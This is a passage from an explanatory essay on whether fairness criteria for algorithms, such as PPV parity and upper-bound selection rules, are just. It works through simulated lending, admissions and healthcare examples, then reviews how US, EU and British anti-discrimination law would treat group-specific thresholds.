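Other principles of justice do not clearly support these rules either. *Distributive Justice as the Foundational Premise of Fair ML* (2022) describes several alternatives to equality, including maximin, which favours whatever rule is best for the worst-off group. If the benefit is access to loans, maximin counts against the bank's rules in both populations, because the group with less access loses more of it. But *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It* (2024) warns that theories of justice about individuals can go wrong when applied to group averages. The worst-off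 individuals in population 3 may include the small group's weakest applicants, some of whom get loans only because of the upper-bound rule. A principle that gives priority to the worst-off individuals could favour that rule if the loans helped them, even though both groups lose on average.

### Rules that do worse on every goal

The 2023 version of *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* judges rules by their consequences. In its main example, a college has one million simulated applicants and can admit a quarter of them. One of the two racial groups has lower average test scores because it has had fewer educational opportunities. Everyone on the admissions committee wants to admit students who are likely to graduate and to admit more students from the disadvantaged group, but the members disagree about how to weigh these goals.

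Corbett-Davies, Goel and their co-authors applied five formal definitions of fairness to this college. Whichever definition the college followed, another policy would have admitted more students from the disadvantaged group and a class more likely to graduate. Every committee member would prefer that policy, however they weigh the two goals.

One of the five definitions, a version of FOR parity, requires that the share of rejected applicants who would have graduated if admitted be the same in both groups. The paper proves that this definition always has the bad result if the groups' scores follow Beta distributions with different averages but the same sum of their two parameters. The scores in population 2 meet these conditions. Suppose a college with 1,000 places had 1,000 applicants from each group with these scores.

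| | Single threshold | FOR parity |
|---|---|---|
| Thresholds (groups 0 and 1) | 0.50 and 0.50 | 0.56 and 0.44 |
| Students admitted from group 0 | 313 | 228 |
| Admitted students who graduate | 688 | 683 |

Another theorem in the paper counts against upper-bound rules in general. If everyone ranks the candidates within each group the same way, then any policy that cannot be improved on one goal without losing on another selects the people above some threshold in each group. In population 3, for instance, the bank could give the small group's 168 loans to its 168 best applicants. The group would get as many loans as under the upper-bound rule, but about 111 would be repaid instead of 92.

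Under PPV parity in population 2, the bank selects the people above a threshold in each group, but it would earn more and lend to more people in group 0 with a single threshold of 0.30. The only advantage of PPV parity is some extra loans to group 1, and more than three quarters of those end in default.

The paper also studies a programme of extra care for patients with complex medical needs. It uses synthetic data that closely mirror the records of about 43,000 white and 5,600 Black patients at an academic hospital. The programme has room for about 1,000 patients, and the score predicts who will have high medical costs. If the programme takes the patients with the highest scores, it enrols 205 Black patients, and 758 of those enrolled turn out to have high costs. Under equal opportunity, it enrols fewer Black patients (113) and fewer patients who turn out to have high costs (747).

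Black patients are the historically disadvantaged group here, but they are more likely to have high costs. A single threshold therefore admits a larger share of their high-cost patients, so equal opportunity raises the threshold for Black patients. Among women aged 25 to 34, the pattern reverses, and parity increases the number of Black patients in the programme. The score is also questionable, because Black patients tend to be sicker than white patients with the same predicted costs.

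These comparisons depend on which goals count. The admissions example assumes that the committee cares only about graduation prospects and diversity, and that every admitted student attends. Someone who values parity for its own sake has a third goal, and may accept losses on the other two. Corbett-Davies and Goel also acknowledge that following a fair procedure might build trust and so improve later results, but they reply that supporters of the common measures often haven't made a clear ethical case for them.

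The paper's most general theorem is also narrower than the paper's conclusions might suggest. It covers only definitions of fairness that impose several constraints at once, such as equalised odds, and it holds for almost all populations. A college that has to satisfy only statistical parity or false positive rate parity can sometimes do so with a policy that no other policy beats on both goals.

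### What equal rates are evidence of

Brian Hedden argues in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021) that predictions can be perfectly fair without satisfying PPV parity or most other parity measures. Imagine that each person gets a coin labelled with its true chance of landing heads, and then goes into room A or room B at random. Someone reads the labels and predicts heads for every coin with a chance above 0.5. These predictions are not unfair to anybody because of the room they are in, but chance could distribute the coins like this:

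| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Coins | 12 at 0.75, 8 at 0.125 | 10 at 0.6, 10 at 0.4 |
| Base rate of heads | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Share predicted heads | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| PPV | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| FOR | 0.125 | 0.40 |
| False positive rate | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| False negative rate | 0.10 | 0.40 |

Even though the base rates are equal, these predictions violate ten of the proposed measures Hedden considers and satisfy only calibration within groups.

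Enforcing PPV parity here would create unfairness where there was none. Suppose everyone with a prediction of heads wins a prize, and the organiser has to equalise the PPVs. Room B's PPV cannot rise above 0.60, so room A's has to fall. The organiser could lower it by also giving prizes to about four people in room A whose coins have a 0.125 chance of landing heads, while people in room B whose coins have a 0.4 chance got nothing.

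Hertweck (2023), in *People are not coins*, summarises a reply to Hedden by Viganò, Hertweck, Heitz and Loi. The label on a coin describes that coin alone, whereas a bank predicts whether someone will repay from how similar people behaved. Viganò et al. argue that this difference matters morally, so a measure that fairness does not require for coins might still be necessary for people. Their argument weakens the analogy but does not show that PPV parity in particular is necessary. Infra-marginality affects people as well as coins, because one group can contain more clear cases than another.

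Hedden's argument is also mainly about predictions, whereas the loan rules are decisions. Hedden accepts that decisions based on fair predictions can be unjust and mentions different thresholds for different groups as a possible remedy. So the argument removes one reason for demanding PPV parity but does not rule out separate thresholds.

Loi, Herlitz and Heidari propose that people who are equal in the features that justify unequal outcomes should have the same statistical prospects of benefit or harm, whatever their group. If the relevant feature is whether someone would repay, then people who would repay should have the same chance of a loan in every group, which is equal opportunity rather than PPV parity. *Distributive Justice as the Foundational Premise of Fair ML* links PPV parity to a different view, on which the people with equal claims are those the bank has selected, so the 32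 strong applicants it refuses in population 3 do not count.

The legal scholar Deborah Hellman argued in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) that PPV concerns what we should believe about someone who has received a positive prediction, while error rates are more closely connected with how an institution treats people, and so with fairness. Her preferred measure is the ratio of the false positive rate to the false negative rate. If this ratio differs between groups, the institution may be more worried about one kind of mistake in one group than in the other. Hedden notes that Hellman regards such a difference as possible evidence of unfairness, not as proof.

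This caution is sensible, because infra-marginality distorts the ratio too. In population 2 with a single threshold, the ratio is about 3 in group 0 and 27 in group 1, even though the bank treats equally risky people alike. Under PPV parity, it is about 0.7 in group 0 and several thousand in group 1. Hellman's measure therefore wrongly suggests unfairness under the single threshold, but it shows a much larger difference when the bank really applies a double standard. Testing for PPV parity, like the outcome test, also wrongly suggests unfairness under the single threshold, and it fails to detect the double standard.

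Maximilian Kasy and Rediet Abebe criticised PPV parity in 2021 because, as Baumann and colleagues summarise their argument, it leaves existing differences between and within groups unquestioned. If past discrimination has made it harder for people in group 0 to repay, a bank that satisfies PPV parity still takes their lower repayment rates as given. In population 2, the bank also reduces their access to loans because of those rates.

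Kasy (2024), in *Algorithmic bias and racial inequality*, adds that most definitions of bias and fairness reflect the decision maker's interests, such as profit, rather than those of disadvantaged groups. Kasy recommends studying how automated decisions change people's welfare, between and within groups. Looking within groups is essential in population 3, because group averages don't show that the small group's strongest applicants have no chance of a loan.

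### Reasons to accept a higher threshold

A higher threshold can protect people from loans that would harm them. In population 2, the people in group 0 who lose their loans have, on average, a 37 per cent chance of repaying. Liu and colleagues assumed that profitable loans benefit borrowers because a default costs the bank more than a repaid loan earns. In the running example, a repaid loan earns the bank more than a default costs it, so the bank profits from lending to some people who will probably default.

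If a default harms borrowers as much as a repaid loan helps them, nobody with a score below 0.5 should want a loan. That is a reason to raise the threshold for both groups, whereas PPV parity lowers it to 0.08 for group 1. A threshold of 0.44 would suit group 0 if a default did them about 0.8 times as much harm as a repaid loan did good, but 0.08 would suit group 1 only if that ratio were below 0.1. Defaults may well do more harm to people with less money to fall back on, but a difference this large is hard to believe.

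Some differences in what is at stake can justify separate thresholds. Corbett-Davies and Goel's 2023 version suggests that a policymaker might require a higher risk before detaining single parents, because jailing them does more harm. The 2018 version also mentions that different lending standards might improve the distribution of wealth in the long run, which would normally mean a lower threshold for the poorer group. In either case, the policymaker would set the thresholds by the expected harm or benefit, and there is no reason to think they would match the ones that equalise repayment rates.

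Another defence is that PPV parity protects the reputation of the people selected. With a single threshold in population 2, group 0's borrowers repay less often than group 1's. An employer or landlord who knew only a borrower's group might therefore trust borrowers from group 0 less. PPV parity removes this reason for distrust, which benefits the people in group 0 who still get loans.

Achieving this benefit harms people who are already worse off. Out of every 100 people in group 0, 41 keep their loans and gain in reputation, while 24 lose their loans. People who would repay but whose records make them look risky lose the most, because they also lose the chance to prove themselves. A bank could instead let reliable borrowers show their own repayment records to others, which would protect their reputation without excluding anyone.

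The argument from reputation does not work for an upper-bound rule. In population 3, 55 per cent of the small group's borrowers repay, but 88 per cent of its refused applicants would have repaid. So anyone who understood the rule would trust a member of the small group more after a refusal than after an approval.

An institution might also think it owes every group equally accurate decisions. If a court's detention orders are mistaken more often for one group, the court may seem to be taking less care with that group. PPV parity makes the share of mistakes among detained defendants the same in every group. But Hedden's coins show that this share can differ even when the decision maker knows everyone's exact probability. If a bank or court does know less about one group, it should collect better information. If a bank instead raises that group's threshold for a loan, it denies loans to some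 members because of its own ignorance.

### Whether to blame the measure or the bank

A supporter of PPV parity could reply that the measure only requires equal repayment rates, and that the bank's pursuit of profit causes the trouble. This is partly true of population 3. The bank could have lent to everyone in the small group at little cost, but only by refusing nearly 300 more people in the disadvantaged group.

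PPV parity would force this choice even on a bank that did not care about profit. The covariance formula shows that the bank can bring the small group's repayment rate below 0.60 only by favouring weaker applicants. To bring the large group's rate up to 0.60, it can lend to at most 41 per cent of that group. A bank that lends to both groups must therefore do one or the other, and the same is true in population 2. The pursuit of profit only determines which option the bank takes.

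Equal opportunity leaves the institution more freedom, and so more responsibility for what it does. In the earlier example with groups A and B, the institution rejected strong candidates from A because it lost slightly less that way than by accepting more people from B. It could have helped B without harming A, so the fault lay with its priorities rather than with the measure. The care programme did not have that option, because it had only about 1,000 places and could not enrol more white patients without turning away Black ones.

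## Whether such rules are lawful in the United States

An American employer or lender would almost certainly break the law if it set a higher threshold for Black applicants or for women, or rejected the top scorers of one race or sex. A good reason would rarely make this lawful. The legality of a group-blind rule tuned to a parity target is harder to judge and depends partly on agency rules that changed in 2025 and 2026. No US court appears to have ruled on a selection rule derived by maximising a payoff under a parity requirement, so any answer has to extend older decisions to a new kind of case.

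### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

US law recognises two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected characteristic, such as race or sex, for example by setting someone's threshold according to their group. Disparate impact means that a policy that mentions no group disproportionately harms one without adequate justification.

The Supreme Court recognised disparate impact in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971). Duke Power required a high school diploma and passing marks on two aptitude tests for its better jobs. Black applicants met these requirements much less often than white applicants, and the company could not show that the requirements were related to job performance.

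Congress wrote the steps of such a case into employment law in 1991. The plaintiff must show that a particular practice causes a disparity, usually in selection rates. The employer must then show that the practice is job-related and necessary for the business. Even if the employer does so, the plaintiff can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an alternative that would serve its needs with less disparity.

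### Separate thresholds in hiring

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bans employment discrimination by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. When Congress ended within-group scoring of the General Aptitude Test Battery, it added section 703(l), which forbids employers to adjust scores or "use different cutoff scores" on employment-related tests on any of these grounds. The section has no exception for accurate predictions, so it bars even Cleary's correction for overprediction, which required the same p of everyone. PPV parity has a weaker legal case because it requires a higher p of the disadvantaged group.

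Courts have not settled whether a model that ranks CVs counts as an employment-related test. The answer may not matter much, because Title VII's general ban on discrimination also covers thresholds that depend on race or sex. In *Los Angeles Department of Water and Power v. Manhart* (1978), an employer made women pay about 15 per cent more than men into a pension fund because women live longer on average. The Supreme Court accepted the statistic but ruled against the employer, because the law protects individuals and many women do not live as long as the average man. An employer that demanded more from a group because its members succeed less often on average would be making the same kind of argument.

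*Manhart* also complicates the use of a single threshold, which requires accurate scores. A model may need group membership as an input to produce them, and an employer that cannot use it may be left with scores that are too high for one group and too low for another.

The main exception concerns physical fitness. The FBI required male trainees to do 30 push-ups and female trainees 14, and a man who did 29 sued. In *Bauer v. Lynch* (2016), a federal appeals court held that an employer may use different standards for men and women if the standards reflect physiological differences and require the same level of fitness. This resembles a correction, because different scores indicate the same underlying quality. The ruling does not protect an employer that requires more of that quality from one group.

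In *Automobile Workers v. Johnson Controls* (1991), the Supreme Court held that a policy which openly treats women differently is disparate treatment even if the employer means well. A battery maker had barred fertile women from jobs that exposed them to lead, in order to protect any children they might conceive. An employer that said it adopted PPV parity to protect the disadvantaged group's reputation would be offering a defence similar to the one the Court rejected.

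Employers have sometimes successfully defended group preferences as affirmative action. In *United Steelworkers v. Weber* (1979) and *Johnson v. Transportation Agency* (1987), the Supreme Court allowed voluntary plans that favoured Black workers and women in jobs from which they had long been largely absent. An employer could not use this defence for a higher threshold for a disadvantaged group, even under those two decisions, because the threshold makes it harder for the group the law was meant to help to get jobs.

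Rejecting high scorers is not in itself illegal. The police department of New London, Connecticut, interviewed only applicants who scored between 20 and 27 on an intelligence test, because it thought smarter recruits would get bored and leave. It turned away Robert Jordan, who had scored 33. Federal courts upheld the policy in *Jordan v. City of New London* (1999, affirmed 2000), noting that the city applied the same limit to everyone. An upper limit for only one race or sex is more open to legal challenge, because a rejected candidate can point to someone from another group who had the same score and got the job.

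Rejected candidates from the more successful group can sue on the same terms as anyone else. Some appeals courts used to require members of a majority group to produce extra evidence that their employer was the unusual kind that discriminates against the majority. In *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025), the Supreme Court unanimously rejected this requirement in the case of a heterosexual woman who said that a state agency had favoured gay colleagues. Under a rule like the one in population 3, the small group's best candidates could sue over the upper limit, and candidates just below the large group's threshold could sue because weaker members of the small group got in.

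In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court limited what employers can do to avoid disparate impact suits. New Haven had given 118 firefighters an examination for promotion, and the results would have left no Black candidate eligible for the vacancies then open. The city threw the results out, saying it feared a disparate impact suit. The Court held, five to four, that this was disparate treatment of the firefighters who had done well. An employer can take such a step only if it has a "strong basis in evidence" for believing it would otherwise lose a disparate impact case.

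PPV parity can hardly meet this test. Disparate impact cases normally compare how often groups are selected, not how well the selected people perform. An employer whose Black recruits succeed less often than its white recruits does not face liability for that gap, so it cannot claim that it raised the threshold for Black applicants to avoid liability.

### Separate thresholds in lending

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) forbids lenders from discriminating by race, colour, religion, national origin, sex, marital status or age. It has no equivalent of section 703(l), but it bans disparate treatment in every aspect of a credit transaction. The bank in population 2 would violate this ban if its two groups were races or sexes. Yang and colleagues assume that such laws prohibit using group membership in credit and employment decisions, including to set thresholds.

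Age is the exception. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which writes the regulation that implements the act, explains in its *Comment for 1002.6* that a statistically sound scoring system may take age into account, provided that applicants aged 62 or over get at least as many points as the most favoured younger group. A lender may also favour older applicants outright. So it can lower the threshold for older applicants but not raise it. If they repaid less often and the lender wanted PPV parity, the usual solution of raising their threshold would be illegal. If they repaid more often, an upper-bound rule that turned away the best of them would be illegal too.

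Lenders used to have one other way to treat groups differently, the special purpose credit programme. A lender could reserve loans for people who would probably not get credit on its ordinary terms, and could require them to share a characteristic such as race. In April 2026 the CFPB barred lenders from using race, colour, national origin or sex in this way, according to its summary of *12 CFR Part 1002*. Raising a group's threshold would not have qualified even before then, because these programmes were meant to extend credit to people who lacked it.

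An upper-bound rule also has a practical problem, because ECOA entitles refused applicants to the specific reasons for the refusal. For the 32 strong applicants in population 3, the true reason would be that their probability of repayment was above the limit for their group. A lender that gave this reason in a letter would be providing direct evidence of disparate treatment.

### How a higher threshold creates a disparate impact

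A higher threshold for the disadvantaged group can produce the kind of gap in selection rates at issue in disparate impact law. Suppose an employer uses a screening score to decide which applicants to consider further. The groups are equal in size and have the score distributions of population 2, but the employer's break-even score is 0.2.

| | Single threshold of 0.2 | PPV parity |
|---|---|---|
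| Threshold for group 0 | 0.20 | 0.44 |
| Group 0 applicants who pass | 82% | 41% |
| Group 1 applicants who pass | 97% | 100% |
| Ratio of the two pass rates | 0.84 | 0.41 |

Practitioners often check such ratios against the four-fifths rule, a guideline that federal agencies published in 1978. It treats a selection rate below 80 per cent of the highest group's rate as a sign of disparate impact. The single threshold passes it, but PPV parity fails it badly. Raghavan and Kim stress in *Limitations of the “Four-Fifths Rule” and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness* that the guideline is only a crude test and not a legal rule for establishing discrimination. But a fall from 82 to 41 per cent would raise concern under any test of selection rates.

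The employer would also struggle to justify the gap, because the less discriminatory alternative is the single threshold, which is better for the employer and lets through twice as many people from group 0. Employers usually argue that such an alternative would give them worse recruits or cost them money.

A plaintiff who knew about the separate thresholds would probably not need to argue disparate impact. The rule isn't neutral, so the plaintiff could claim disparate treatment, and business necessity is no defence to that claim under Title VII. Disparate impact matters more when an institution gets a similar result without mentioning groups. For instance, a bank might require equal repayment rates at all its branches, which would raise the threshold at branches where customers repay less often. If most customers at those branches were Black, the policy could have a large disparate impact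 without using anyone's race.

Disparate impact law gives much less protection to the top scorers whom an upper-bound rule rejects. In population 3, the bank lends to 84 per cent of the small group and 55 per cent of the large one, so the small group appears to be doing well when judged by selection rates. Its rejected top scorers would have to claim disparate treatment instead.

### Disparate impact law in December 2026

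In April 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible". According to Harvard EELP, an environmental law programme, the order directed agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority, officials to review pending cases, and the Attorney General to determine whether federal law overrides state laws that use the standard. An executive order cannot repeal a statute or overturn a Supreme Court decision, so the effect differs from field to field.

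| Field | Main federal law | Are disparate impact claims available? |
|---|---|---|
| Employment | Title VII | Yes, by statute, but federal agencies have been told to deprioritise them |
| Credit in general | ECOA | The regulation now rules them out; two lawsuits challenge it |
| Housing and mortgages | Fair Housing Act | Yes, under a 2015 Supreme Court decision |
| Organisations with federal funding | Title VI | Not in private suits; the Justice and Transportation Departments have also ended them under their own rules |
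| Public bodies | Equal Protection Clause | No; plaintiffs must prove a discriminatory purpose |

Title VI of the Civil Rights Act bans discrimination by race, colour or national origin in programmes that receive federal money. According to the National Law Review, the Supreme Court ruled in 2001 that private individuals cannot sue under the Justice Department's disparate impact regulations, which left enforcement to the government. The Department of Justice (2025) withdrew the relevant parts of those regulations on 10 December 2025, and the Department of Transportation later did the same with its own.

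The change to credit law is more contested. The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) removed the "effects test", which had been in the regulation since 1977, and stated that ECOA does not allow disparate impact claims. GAO's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026) confirms that the change took effect on 21 July 2026.

The CFPB argues that ECOA's wording does not allow disparate impact claims. Title VII forbids practices that "otherwise adversely affect" workers, and the Fair Housing Act forbids making housing "otherwise" unavailable. Both phrases refer to effects, whereas ECOA only forbids discriminating "on the basis of" a characteristic. Opponents cite a 1976 Senate report stating that courts could consider the effects of a lender's practices. They also note that the mortgage lending part of the Fair Housing Act has no wording about effects either, yet the Supreme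 Court held in 2015 that it allows disparate impact claims. The CFPB replies that a nearby exemption for property appraisers would make no sense if that part did not allow such claims, and that ECOA has no such exemption.

The CFPB also fears that disparate impact liability pushes lenders to consider race when they design their policies. Critics answered that it gave no examples. Some added that credit, unlike college admission, is not limited to a fixed number of places, so helping one applicant need not harm another. That is normally true of lending, but a parity requirement changes it. Under PPV parity in population 2, the number of people in group 0 who get loans depends on how well group 1 repays.

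The National Fair Housing Alliance and three other organisations sued in Washington over the new rule, in a *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) dated 27 May. Two of the Alliance's partners, BLDS and SolasAI, are firms that test lending models for unequal effects. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association filed a second suit in Boston on 29 October, as Rouzer (2026) reports in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*. The courts, not the CFPB, will ultimately decide what ECOA means. Until then, the statute protects lenders who rely in good faith on an official regulation, even if a court later strikes it down.

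Mortgage lenders remain exposed to disparate impact claims. HUD (2026), the federal housing department, began withdrawing its disparate impact regulations in January 2026. But Nixon Peabody's *HUD rescinds disparate impact regulations* (2026) points out that the Supreme Court's 2015 decision, *Inclusive Communities*, would still apply without them. In that decision, the Court also warned against basing liability on statistics alone, because doing so could lead to quotas.

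Some states add their own rules to federal law. Since January 2026, Illinois has barred employers from using artificial intelligence that has a discriminatory effect and from using postal codes as proxies for protected groups. California extended its employment discrimination rules to automated systems in October 2025. In September 2026, fourteen state attorneys general said they would keep enforcing state and federal antidiscrimination protections (Smith, 2026, *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections*).

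New Jersey's disparate impact rules took effect in late 2025. Lee (2026) reports in *MBA files lawsuit to halt New Jersey's disparate-impact rules* that lawyers for the Mortgage Bankers Association call them the most expansive in the country. The association has asked a federal court to strike them down. It argues that lenders could comply only by making race-conscious choices, which federal law forbids, according to Romero (2026) in *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*. This overstates the problem, since a lender can often reduce a gap between groups by dropping a requirement that predicts little. But if a gap remains after the lender has made its scores as accurate as it can, there is a real conflict between closing it and avoiding race-conscious choices.

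Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination, as passed in 2024, covered both unlawful differential treatment and unlawful impact. It exempted systems used only to widen an applicant pool in order to increase diversity or redress past discrimination. A higher threshold for a disadvantaged group narrows the pool, so it would not have qualified for the exemption. The legislature postponed the law in 2025, and in December of that year the president singled it out for criticism in another executive order, which also set up a task force to challenge state laws on artificial intelligence.

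### Schools, courts and other public bodies

The Equal Protection Clause of the Constitution binds public bodies, including public schools and criminal courts. A public body that classifies people by race must show that the classification is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, a test called strict scrutiny. Classification by sex needs a somewhat weaker but still substantial justification, which the San Francisco school district failed to give in *Berkelman*.

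In *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023), the Supreme Court struck down the use of race in admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina. Harvard is private, but it accepts federal money, so Title VI holds it to the same standard as a public university. The Court said that race may never count against an applicant, and that in admissions an advantage for some is a disadvantage for others. It named two interests it had accepted as compelling outside higher education: remedying specific, identified cases of illegal discrimination, and preventing imminent danger in prisons, such as a race riot.

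Equalising success rates serves neither interest. A college that set a higher threshold for Black applicants to achieve PPV parity would directly count their race against them. The imagined court in the COMPAS example did the same to non-Caucasian defendants by setting a stricter threshold for them. An upper-bound rule for any racial group would need the same justification.

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the best-known decision on COMPAS, the Supreme Court of Wisconsin let a judge consider a COMPAS score that took the defendant's sex into account, partly because this made the prediction more accurate. The decision does not settle any of these questions, because the defendant had argued that he was denied due process, not equal protection, and nobody had adjusted the thresholds to achieve parity.

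### Group-blind rules tuned to parity

A group-blind rule doesn't openly treat anyone differently by group, but when a designer tunes it to achieve parity, its thresholds depend on how typical a person's features are of each group.

Under the CFPB's new commentary on ECOA, neutral criteria are lawful unless they act as proxies for protected characteristics and a lender "designed or applied" them to advantage or disadvantage people because of those characteristics. The ban covers advantages too, so intending to help a group is no defense. In the earlier example, the length of a credit record predicted repayment, but the bank raised the threshold for long records by 0.1 because they were more common in the advantaged group. A regulator could treat that extra 0.1 as a proxy, but the bank could answer that the higher threshold applied to everyone with a long record. No court has yet decided which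 reading is correct.

Under *Ricci*, employers have more freedom when designing a test than after seeing its results. The Supreme Court said that before giving a test, an employer may consider how to design it so that people of all races have a fair opportunity. Training a model before anyone applies looks more like designing a test than discarding its results. But the Court was thinking of fair tests, and may not have meant to let an employer search for whichever features bring the hiring rates closer together.

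Two cases about selective public schools are the closest precedents. Thomas Jefferson High School in Virginia dropped its entrance examination and reserved places for the top students of each local middle school. Asian Americans' share of offers fell from 73 to 54 per cent. In *Coalition for TJ v. Fairfax County School Board* (2023), a federal appeals court upheld the plan, partly because Asian American applicants still won more than their proportionate share of places. Another appeals court upheld a Boston plan based on grades and postal codes. The Supreme Court declined to hear either case, over the objections of two justices. Both plans were simple policies written by people, and a court might be less tolerant of a formula that contains an explicit estimate of each applicant's likely race.

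The present Justice Department takes a stricter view. In July 2025 guidance, it warned recipients of federal funds that neutral criteria can be unlawful if an organisation picks them because they correlate with race or sex. The guidance does not bind courts, but it shows universities and contractors what the government might sue over.

A group-blind rule does not necessarily protect an institution from disparate impact claims either. In the example with credit records, the bank halved its lending to both groups. This narrowed the gap between their rates, but the ratio stayed at 0.5, below the 0.8 threshold of the four-fifths rule. Raghavan and Kim warn more generally that parity tests raise new problems when developers use them as a target instead of a check, including the risk that developers will game them.

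### Whether designers may take race into account

Several legal scholars think the law allows more than these cases suggest. Pauline Kim, Raghavan's co-author, argued in *Race-Aware Algorithms* (2022) that considering race while building a model is not the same as deciding about a person because of race. In her view, for example, a developer who removes a feature because it predicts badly for Black applicants is merely avoiding discrimination and needs no special justification. Deborah Hellman also argued in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* that using race inside a model is not always disparate treatment. A model might use race to set the weight of another fact that predicts reoffending in one group but not in another.

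Jason Bent's *Is Algorithmic Affirmative Action Legal?* (2020) goes further and concludes that both Title VII and the Constitution can allow models with race-aware fairness constraints. Bent also recommends pursuing the same goals through formally race-neutral methods. These may be safer in court, but they are the methods that hurt masked candidates.

Others doubt that courts would uphold such designs. Solon Barocas and Andrew Selbst warned in *Big Data's Disparate Impact* (2016) that *Ricci* could prevent an employer from correcting a model after seeing its results. In *Affirmative Algorithms* (2020), Daniel Ho and Alice Xiang argued that most technical methods for fairness are incompatible with the Supreme Court's admissions cases, which reject fixed numerical weights for race. The 2023 decision has strengthened their argument, and Kim, Hellman and Bent all wrote before it. Kim's distinction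 still seems sound for removing a bad predictor, since nobody's result then depends on their race. It does not support separate thresholds, which make the result depend on race for everyone who scores between them.

Ho and Xiang found the cases on government contracts more promising. In those cases, courts have accepted numerical remedies if a public body could show that it had itself discriminated and could measure the effect. An institution relying on these cases would have to base its adjustment on the harm it had done. If it had unfairly kept a group out, the remedy would be a lower threshold for that group, whereas PPV parity usually raises the threshold.

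## Whether such rules are lawful in the European Union and Britain

European and British law would very probably prohibit both loan rules if the bank's groups were defined by sex or ethnicity. Both also leave little room for separate thresholds that favour a disadvantaged group. Lawyers disagree more about how far an institution may correct a biased model before the correction counts as a preference.

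### Direct and indirect discrimination

EU law prohibits two kinds of discrimination, direct and indirect, which roughly correspond to disparate treatment and disparate impact in the United States. Direct discrimination means treating someone less favourably because of a protected characteristic. Indirect discrimination means applying an apparently neutral rule that puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage, unless the rule is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. The bans on race and sex discrimination cover both jobs and services such as loans. EU law bans discrimination based on age, religion, disability and sexual orientation only in employment, although some member states go further.

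Separate thresholds for the two groups are direct discrimination on an ordinary reading of the law, because some rejected applicants would have got loans if they had belonged to the other group. As under US law, rejected members of either group could complain about the upper-bound rule in population 3.

An institution can justify indirect discrimination with a good enough reason, but EU law excuses direct discrimination only in a few specified cases. *Gender equality at work*, a summary by the Court of Justice of the European Union of its own decisions, gives examples from the armed forces. An army may reserve front-line commando units for men, but Germany could not keep women out of nearly all posts involving weapons. No exception covers a bank that wants its borrowers to repay at equal rates.

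The bank also could not say that it was avoiding indirect discrimination. As in the United States, such cases usually depend on how many members of a group a rule excludes. For instance, the Court objected to a minimum height of 1.70 metres at the Greek police school because it excluded far more women than men and did not appear to be necessary for police work. PPV parity in population 2 widens the gap between the groups' exclusion rates.

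Group-blind rules are more likely to be challenged as indirect discrimination than as direct discrimination. But the EU Court of Justice treats refusing to hire a woman because she is pregnant as direct sex discrimination, since only women can be pregnant. It has not yet decided whether the same reasoning applies to a combination of features from which a model can infer someone's sex almost perfectly.

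### Why accurate statistics may not help

EU legislation once let member states allow insurers to charge men and women different premiums if reliable data supported the difference. The Court of Justice struck down this exception in *Test-Achats* (2011). *The Neutrality Fallacy* (Weerts, Xenidis and colleagues, 2024) explains that insurers had used sex as a proxy for factors such as life expectancy or driving behaviour, and that the Court found this incompatible with equal treatment. The US Supreme Court had reasoned similarly about pensions in *Manhart*.

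A lender therefore could not defend a higher threshold for men by showing that men repay less often. Even Cleary's correction for overprediction, which requires the same p from everyone, looks legally doubtful if it adjusts marks according to sex. Weerts and colleagues think that adding a fixed amount to one group's scores would almost certainly be unlawful, even if it made the scores more accurate, unless the protected characteristic itself affects the outcome.

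Models that use group membership only to interpret other facts may be more likely to be lawful than rules that raise the bar for a disadvantaged group or reject another group's best candidates. For example, heart disease can cause different symptoms in women and men, so a model that knows a patient's sex may interpret those symptoms better. If using sex this way harms nobody, it may not count as discrimination.

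### Preferences for equally qualified candidates

Positive action means measures to overcome a group's existing disadvantages, from targeted advertising and training to quotas. EU law allows member states to adopt such measures but does not require them, except for duties towards disabled workers.

The two loan rules fit this argument poorly. In population 2, PPV parity takes loans from the group that already gets fewer. In population 3, it reduces lending to both groups, so neither group's disadvantage shrinks. A bank could try the argument in population 2 if group 1 were historically disadvantaged, for example if group 1 were women and they repaid more reliably than men. But women would already get loans more often than men, and lowering their threshold to 0.08 would put very weak applicants ahead of much stronger ones. The Court's decisions on jobs for women rule out such preferences.

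The Court developed its position in four cases about public employment.

| Case | Preference | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *Kalanke* (1995) | Women with the same qualifications as men always got priority where women were under-represented | Unlawful |
| *Marschall* (1997) | The same, unless reasons specific to a male candidate tipped the balance | Lawful |
| *Badeck* (2000) | Priority for equally qualified women, but not automatically | Lawful |
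| *Abrahamsson* (2000) | Sufficiently qualified women got priority over better-qualified men | Unlawful |

*Abrahamsson* is the case closest to the loan rules. The University of Göteborg advertised a chair under a Swedish programme to increase the number of female professors. In a vote on scientific merit, Leif Anderson got five votes and a woman named Destouni got three. When the selection board also considered the equality rule, Destouni won by six to two, but she withdrew. The head of the university then appointed Elisabet Fogelqvist, although most of the board judged the gap between her and Anderson to be considerable.

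The European Court of Justice's *Abrahamsson and Anderson* (2000) held that EU law did not allow this preference. The Swedish rule did not apply if the difference in merit was so great that the appointment would no longer be objective. But nobody could say exactly where that limit lay, so the choice among sufficiently qualified candidates ultimately came down to their sex. Restricting the programme to a small, fixed number of posts did not make it lawful. The Court did accept a preference between candidates of "equivalent or substantially equivalent merits" if the employer assessed everyone objectively and considered their personal situations.

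Weerts and colleagues suggest that an employer could treat two candidates as equally qualified if their scores differ by no more than, say, 0.05, and then prefer the one from the under-represented group. If two groups' thresholds differ by d, nobody is rejected in favor of a member of the other group who scores more than d lower. The thresholds would therefore fit this approach if candidates whose scores differ by d can still count as equally qualified.

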